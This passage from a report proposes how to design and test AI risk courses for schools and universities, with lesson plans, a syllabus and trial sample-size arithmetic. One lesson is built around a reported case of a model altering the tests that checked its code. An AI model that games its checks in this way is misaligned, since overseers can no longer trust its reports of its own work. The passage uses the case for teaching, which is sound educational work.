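Here "place" is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The middle term describes the steady rise, and the 12 is the effect of being offered a place. If scores are spread evenly, about 37% of admitted applicants and 15% of rejected applicants end up in AI safety. Comparing the two groups would suggest an effect of 22 percentage points, but 10 of those points would come from selection.

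News about AI and changes in the job market affect applicants on both sides of the cut-off, so they don't explain the jump in outcomes there. The method fails if staff admit favourites who scored just below the cut-off. It also underestimates a programme's effect if rejected applicants get similar training elsewhere, which is easy when several programmes use similar reading lists.

Someone with experience at ML4Good also objected that three people in a group of 15 may account for most of its impact, and that comparing applicants near the cut-off would not measure the effect on those three. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect on their careers might be smaller. Both could be right. The comparison would help a programme decide whether to admit ten more people, but not whether the programme should exist.

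The biggest practical obstacle is sample size. Even a simple comparison would need about 200 people on each side of the cut-off to detect a 12-point jump reliably, and a regression discontinuity needs more. Some programmes take only 12 to 30 people at a time, so they would have to pool their data. BlueDot's 2022 course was larger, but it accepted 342 of 450 applicants. That leaves only 108 people for comparison, many of whom would not have been close to the cut-off.

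MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made around 120 offers. In its largest track, it used a combined score to choose who reached the final stage, but mentors then ranked the remaining candidates themselves, so there was no single cut-off for an offer. MATS could still compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first on the waiting list. To reuse old applications for research, it would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis.

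### No trial evidence from schools

Pupils don't apply for compulsory lessons, so schools have no admission scores to compare and would need a randomized trial to measure the effects. None of the studies of AI courses described here was a randomized trial, and none took place in a school. So far, then, no trial supports claims that AI risk lessons frighten pupils or make them better informed. The students closest in age to school pupils were the first-year engineering students in India, some of whom were 17, and their course was about energy use, bias and jobs.

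## How to design and test an AI risk course

Designers of an AI risk course have to rely on evidence from climate change and evolution education, and use their own judgement where that evidence is missing. Many of their choices depend on the purpose of the course, and people who teach such subjects disagree about what that should be.

### What the course is for

Some people want education to produce informed citizens. Carattini and colleagues wrote that nationwide curriculum reforms could bring a country closer to that ideal. On this view, an AI risk course succeeds if students can follow the public argument and judge it for themselves, and loss of control is one of several topics. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a University of Texas course for students of any subject that gives one week to alignment and existential threats, alongside weeks on robotics, bias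 and misinformation.

Others, such as BlueDot Impact, want more researchers. BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of the applicants to its AGI Strategy course and tells people to consider whether they will act on the material within six months. The case for this aim is that the field is tiny. In October, BlueDot Impact published an estimate that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?* (Arold, 2023) likewise recommended science education to address the shortage of scientists and engineers.

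This aim makes sense for a selective course but not for compulsory lessons. If every school in the world taught AI risk and the number of AI safety workers rose by 23%, as Arold estimated for life scientists, the field would gain about 600 people, or roughly 13 from each year group of working age. The field may grow, but so few recruits would not justify lessons for millions of pupils.

A third group values education because it builds support for policy. Bradley and colleagues judged the French climate workshop mainly by this standard, and described climate education as a "low-cost tool to build political support". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is close could argue that schools should build support for AI regulation, because voters may not have time to reach that view on their own. But whether and how to regulate AI is an open question, and a government that wanted less regulation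 could use the same kind of lessons to build support for its position.

| | Informed citizens | Research workforce | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Everyone | Keen applicants | Everyone |
| Critics of the risk case | Required reading | Read when they improve the research | Read in order to rebut them |
| Policy | Several options | Problems to work on | The case for one option |
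| Last session | What people on all sides are doing | Jobs and grants | How to campaign |
| Success | Better arguments, better-judged confidence | More people in safety jobs | More support for the policy |

Both model courses below aim to produce informed citizens. The university course also gives students practice in research, which is equally useful whether they end up doubting the danger or wanting to work on it.

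### Which choices have evidence behind them

Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Governance in Higher Education* that the teaching of AI ethics lacks robust evidence about which methods work. Most of the useful evidence for teaching AI risk comes from other subjects.

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Train teachers first | Carattini and colleagues: students' scores rose by almost 6 points | Good for climate lessons |
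| Teach responses as well as dangers | Bradley and colleagues: mood improved after a workshop that did both | Moderate; nobody tested this feature alone |
| Show a spread of estimates, not one speaker per side | Koehler: paired comments hid agreement among economists | Moderate for consensus, untested for forecasts |
| Take fear seriously | Ojala: students of such teachers had more active hope | Weak; a survey cannot show the cause |
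| Let teachers of older students share a view | Hess and McAvoy: classes did not move towards the teacher's ideology | Weak; mostly self-reports |
| Keep forecasts separate from policy | Kahan: people resist warnings that seem to justify unwelcome rules | Judgement based on a theory |
| Begin at about 15 | No comparison of ages | Judgement |

Teachers in the Italian study knew even less about climate policy than about climate science. A teacher training day on AI risk should therefore spend as much time on laws and institutions as on how models work.

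### Six lessons for 15-year-olds

In the first lesson, pupils train a language model on paper. They take a page of a children's story, count which words follow "the", and use the counts to continue a sentence. Then half the class answers questions while the other half scores the answers by a secret rule that rewards length. The answers should soon get longer without getting better. This second exercise is a crude version of how companies train models with scores, and it lets pupils discover that an answer can score highly without being what the scorer wanted.

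The second lesson covers a documented failure, such as a model that altered the tests checking its code. Pupils read the developer's account and a comment from a specialist who finds the behaviour unremarkable. They mark the passages that describe what the model did, what its operators had allowed it to do, and what each writer infers about future systems. The hacks of summer 2026 would be more exciting, but experts disagree about how far the operators' settings explain them, so they work better as a second case, once the class has understood the first.

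In the third lesson, pupils give probabilities for ten events they can check by the last lesson, such as rain on Friday or the release of a particular AI model. Their score for each event is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A pupil who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a pupil who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The class then looks at two old forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Paul Christiano's forecast of AI performance at the mathematical olympiad was too cautious.

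The fourth lesson is about the range of expert views. Pupils see a chart with one dot for each expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The chart has to state who answered, when, and what exactly the question was, because extinction within ten years and serious harm within a century can't share an axis. It should also show how many people declined to give a number. Suppose 100 researchers answered like this (the numbers are invented):

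| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 30 |
| 1% to 5% | 30 |
| 5% to 20% | 25 |
| 20% to 50% | 10 |
| Over 50% | 5 |

Pupils can write two accurate newspaper headlines from the same answers. One could be that most researchers put the chance at 5% or less, and the other that the average is about 11%, because a few very high answers pull the average up. Afterwards pupils read short statements from four people at different points on the chart, including the middle.

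The fifth lesson teaches policy through role play. *Beyond costs* (2025) describes compulsory workshops in Norwegian secondary schools where groups of students acted out a town hall meeting on climate policy as the mayor, industry, environmental organisations and local workers. For AI, the groups could play an AI company, a patients' charity hoping for new medicines, a trade union, a small software firm and a security official worried about China. They would argue over compulsory incident reports, licences for the most powerful models, a pause, and no new rules. Because the teacher assigns the roles, nobody has to reveal a personal opinion. The Norwegian sessions lasted 90 minutes, so in a shorter lesson pupils would have to read their briefs beforehand.

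In the last lesson, pupils score their forecasts and find out what people and institutions are doing about AI risk. Each pair looks up one example, such as a company's safety team, a government institute, a campaign for a pause or a campaign against regulation. The teacher should also explain what these institutions cannot yet do, because pupils who hear only about institutes and laws may conclude that the problem is under control. After the three-hour French workshop, students rated their government's efforts on climate change slightly higher, by 0.22 points on an 11-point scale. Pupils also practise something they can do about present harms, such as tracing a suspicious video to its source.

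### Twelve weeks at university

| Weeks | Subject | Students' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | How models learn | Build a small language model; first debate |
| 3–4 | Failures and present harms | Choose a published result to replicate |
| 5 | Forecasts and expert surveys | Submit their own estimates, with reasons |
| 6–8 | Loss of control: the case, the critics, the replies | Argue an assigned side; second debate |
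| 9–10 | Policy | Draft a rule and the best objection to it |
| 11 | Institutions and careers | Finish the replication |
| 12 | Results | Defend the replication before outsiders |

Students can build a small model even in an introductory course. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a course at the University of Washington Bothell where students build a language model from scratch so that they understand a tool they have to use. The weeks on failures can use the classification by Weuts and colleagues, which traces failures to a system's data, its goals, the way it generalises, the people using it or the people overseeing it. Students who sort real incidents into these groups will find that many belong in several.

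The replication project runs from week 4 to week 12 in teams of four. Each team writes down in advance what would count as a successful replication, repeats the experiment on a freely available model, then changes one thing. BlueDot Impact has published student projects of this kind that took five weeks. In one, Ivan Wiryadi tested whether simple classifiers that spot high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity still worked in Indonesian. On one model, their accuracy score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Computing for projects like this typically costs a few hundred dollars.

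A team whose replication fails should be able to get full marks, or students will learn to choose only results they expect to replicate. Every report should also explain what the experiment shows about models in ordinary use and about future models, though it will often show very little about future ones.

Students who can't program could do an experiment like the one described in *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026). Teams of undergraduates at George Mason University, mostly from outside science and engineering, tested whether chatbots that explain themselves fluently also reason correctly. The teams later defended their final projects before evaluators from industry, charities and education.

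The required reading for weeks 6 to 8 includes critics of the risk case, with Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and at least one technical argument against rapid self-improvement. Each week, two students must also find the weakest step in the main reading, and two others must repair it. These requirements address the Harvard student's complaint that their course treated industry work as gospel. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a four-day event in Berkeley that ended on 3 September, also used debates with assigned positions.

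Shehu holds two rounds of debates so that she can compare them. In this course, the same students would debate in weeks 2 and 8, swapping sides in between. This might make them fairer to the side they dislike. That is a guess, but recordings of the two debates would provide some evidence.

### Labels and the teacher's own view

Both courses label each claim as settled, a forecast or a value question. Many sentences need splitting first, such as "Models already cheat, so they will escape our control and we should stop building them", which contains one of each. The 15-year-olds get an answer key, written by the people who maintain the unit, and can challenge a label if they bring evidence. University students label the claims themselves and defend their labels in their reports.

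The school teacher states settled claims plainly and does not volunteer an opinion on unsettled ones. If a pupil asks for the teacher's opinion of the forecast after the fourth lesson, the teacher can give it honestly, along with the best argument against it. On whether to pause AI development, a teacher in England should present the options without giving an opinion.

A university lecturer has more freedom than a schoolteacher but may also have more to disclose. The syllabus should list the lecturer's employers, grants and shares in AI companies from the first week. The lecturer should share an estimate of the risk only after students hand in theirs in week 5, so that they don't start from the lecturer's number. A colleague with a different view then marks a sample of essays without seeing the lecturer's grades. If the two markers disagree mainly about essays that reach one conclusion, the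 department has found a problem with the marking that a statement of neutrality would not have revealed.

### Frightened students, keen students and old material

Before the school unit starts, teachers tell parents and the school's counsellor what it covers. Pupils hand in anonymous questions a week ahead. For *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly asked educators in October what their students wanted to know, and one question was whether we should fear AI. Teachers can tell from questions like this how frightened the class already is.

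The unit uses no disaster films, and no lesson ends on the danger alone. Any pupil may leave the room without giving a reason. Two weeks after the unit, the teacher asks everyone privately about sleep, schoolwork and friendships, and refers anyone who is struggling to the counsellor. University students also get information about counselling and can switch to a project on present harms. These precautions are sensible, but no study has tested them for AI lessons.

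Career information should help students who want it without recruiting the others. BlueDot Impact tells applicants to its *Technical AI Safety* course "We don't just teach" and promises to help them into jobs, which is fair for people who applied for that. In school, a single sheet should list work connected with AI, from safety research to nursing with AI tools, and the subjects each job requires. It should have no application links, and the teacher should not pass on the names of promising pupils.

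The university session in week 11 has four speakers: a safety researcher, a regulator, someone who works on present harms and someone who considered the field and chose another. Nobody collects students' email addresses at the session. The speakers should explain how hard the field is to enter as well as why it appeals to people. MATS, for example, offered places to only about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026.

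Some of the material will last longer than the rest. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends designing "for transfer, not tools" because training on particular products loses its value quickly. In the school unit, the paper language model and the forecasting exercise could stay the same for years. The failure, the chart and the policy options go on separate dated sheets that expire after six months. A subject association could pay a small panel to replace these sheets so that busy teachers don't have to. The panel would include at least one member who fears loss of control and one who thinks that fear is exaggerated.

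At university, the lecturer revises the course every year, and each team's last task is to propose a replacement for one outdated reading. Lecturers will be tempted to let AI write the new exercises. Pisan's students endorsed a good rule for this, that instructors must complete any AI-generated assignment themselves before setting it.

### What the trial should measure

The school unit is the easier course to test, because many classes could take it in the same year. Researchers should publish which outcomes they will measure before the first lesson, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. A climate workshop trial in the AEA RCT Registry, an economists' register of trials, has one main measure of behaviour, which combines the number of tasks people do, the time they spend and the money they raise. Each component is also a secondary outcome.

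Knowledge should be the main outcome for an AI risk course. Half of the test would cover facts. In the other half, pupils would give the best argument that people could lose control of AI and the best reply to it. Someone who didn't write the lessons should write the test, and the markers shouldn't know which pupils took the unit.

Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the things a pupil calls 80% likely turn out to be true. Nobody can score an estimate of the probability of an AI takeover, so pupils would give probabilities for ten factual statements and ten events that might happen within the year. At least half of those events should have nothing to do with AI. Otherwise, in a year of rapid AI progress, a course that only made pupils expect more from AI would seem to have improved their judgement.

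The political outcome to measure is the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning pupils' answers on settled facts. Researchers should record views on an AI pause separately. Many 15-year-olds don't support a party, so a short values questionnaire would work better than asking how they would vote. Political opinions are also sensitive data under British and European law.

Distress needs its own threshold. Evaluators should count pupils as distressed if worry about AI has disturbed their sleep, schoolwork or friendships in the past two weeks, and report the share who meet this threshold rather than the average level of worry. The last outcome is what pupils choose to study after 16. It shows whether the unit influences their choices, but more pupils choosing computer science would not make the unit better.

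Pupils answer the questions before the unit, two weeks after it and one year later. By then, most English pupils who took the unit at 14 or 15 will be in their last year before the GCSE exams, still at the same school and choosing what to study next. Unlike in the French trial, the comparison classes have to go without the lessons until the follow-up ends. Schools that agree to wait could get the materials for their next year group.

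The follow-up should take place in lesson time, since few of the French students answered theirs. Its timing within the lesson also matters. *Engaging young people for a more inclusive national energy transition* (2025) reports that 66 of 286 Norwegian students skipped a questionnaire, mainly because they were tired or uninterested, or wanted to start the break immediately after it.

Requiring parental consent can also distort the results. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), a classroom experiment on climate change, parents had to consent before their children took part. If the parents of anxious children refuse more often, a trial of an AI risk course will underestimate distress, so researchers should report how many parents refused in each group.

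### How many classes the trial needs

Classes should be chosen at random to take the unit, and the simplest arrangement is one class per school. Using two classes in each school, one with the unit and one without, would halve the number of schools needed, but a pupil frightened by the unit could alarm friends in the comparison class, which would make the unit look safer than it is.

Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly more than the French workshop's 0.16. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. These choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, given by Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. If chance assigned each pupil separately, the trial would need:

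2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 pupils per arm

Pupils in the same class share a teacher and influence each other, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 strangers. The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. If it is 0.1 and classes have 25 pupils, the sample has to grow by this factor:

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

The number of classes in each arm is then:

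392 × 3.4 ÷ 25 = 53.3, which rounds up to 54

The whole trial therefore needs 108 classes and 2,700 pupils. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Classes per arm |
|---|---|
| As above | 54 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.05 | 35 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.2 | about 91 |
| Effect of 0.16, as in France | 84 |
| Only 20 pupils in each class answer | 57 |
| A fifth of the classes drop out | 68 |
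| The first test predicts half of the variation in later scores | 27 |

Losing a fifth of the classes weakens the trial much more than losing a fifth of the pupils in every class. For the same reason, bigger classes hardly help, and the trial would still need 47 classes per arm with 50 pupils in each. By this formula, an experiment with 90 pupils per group, like the climate experiment that required parents' consent, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

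The intraclass correlation is the riskiest assumption. *Does the classroom level matter in the design of educational trials?* (Demack, 2019) describes an English maths trial that assumed a correlation of 0.05 at class level. The classes differed far more than assumed, which raised the smallest effect the trial could detect from about 0.25 standard deviations to between 0.41 and 0.48. English schools often group pupils by ability for maths, so citizenship classes may differ less from one another than maths classes do. A pilot in 20 classes would give a rough estimate of the correlation and reveal any serious distress before thousands of pupils took the unit.

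The 54 classes are enough to test the main outcome. Testing all five outcomes at the 5% level would give roughly a one in four chance of at least one false positive if the outcomes were independent. Testing each at the 1% level would solve this but require 80 classes per arm.

The trial would detect only fairly common harm. Suppose 5% of pupils in the comparison classes report disruption to their sleep, schoolwork or friendships, with an intraclass correlation of 0.02. The trial could then reliably detect a rise to a little over 8%, or nearly one extra pupil in every class. It would probably miss a rise of one extra pupil in every three classes, so counsellors' records and teachers' reports would still be needed to help find such harm.

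Political differences are easier to study in a trial that assigns whole classes than in one that assigns individuals. Left-leaning and right-leaning pupils in the same class share a teacher, so the teacher's influence cancels out when researchers compare them. If every class split evenly between left and right, 57 classes per arm could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in how the two groups respond. If only 16 of the 25 pupils in each class leaned either way, the trial would need 89 classes per arm. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take more than 220 classes even with an even split, so a finding of "no polarization" from 54 classes would rule out only a large effect.

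A university can't supply 108 classes, but it can hold a lottery for places on an oversubscribed course. A lottery that admits 60 students and turns away 60 could reliably detect an effect of about half a standard deviation or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 392 students per arm. Seven lotteries of this size, held at several universities or over several years, would provide that many, plus some more to allow for students who learn together. The universities would have to use the same test throughout, even if they revised the readings.
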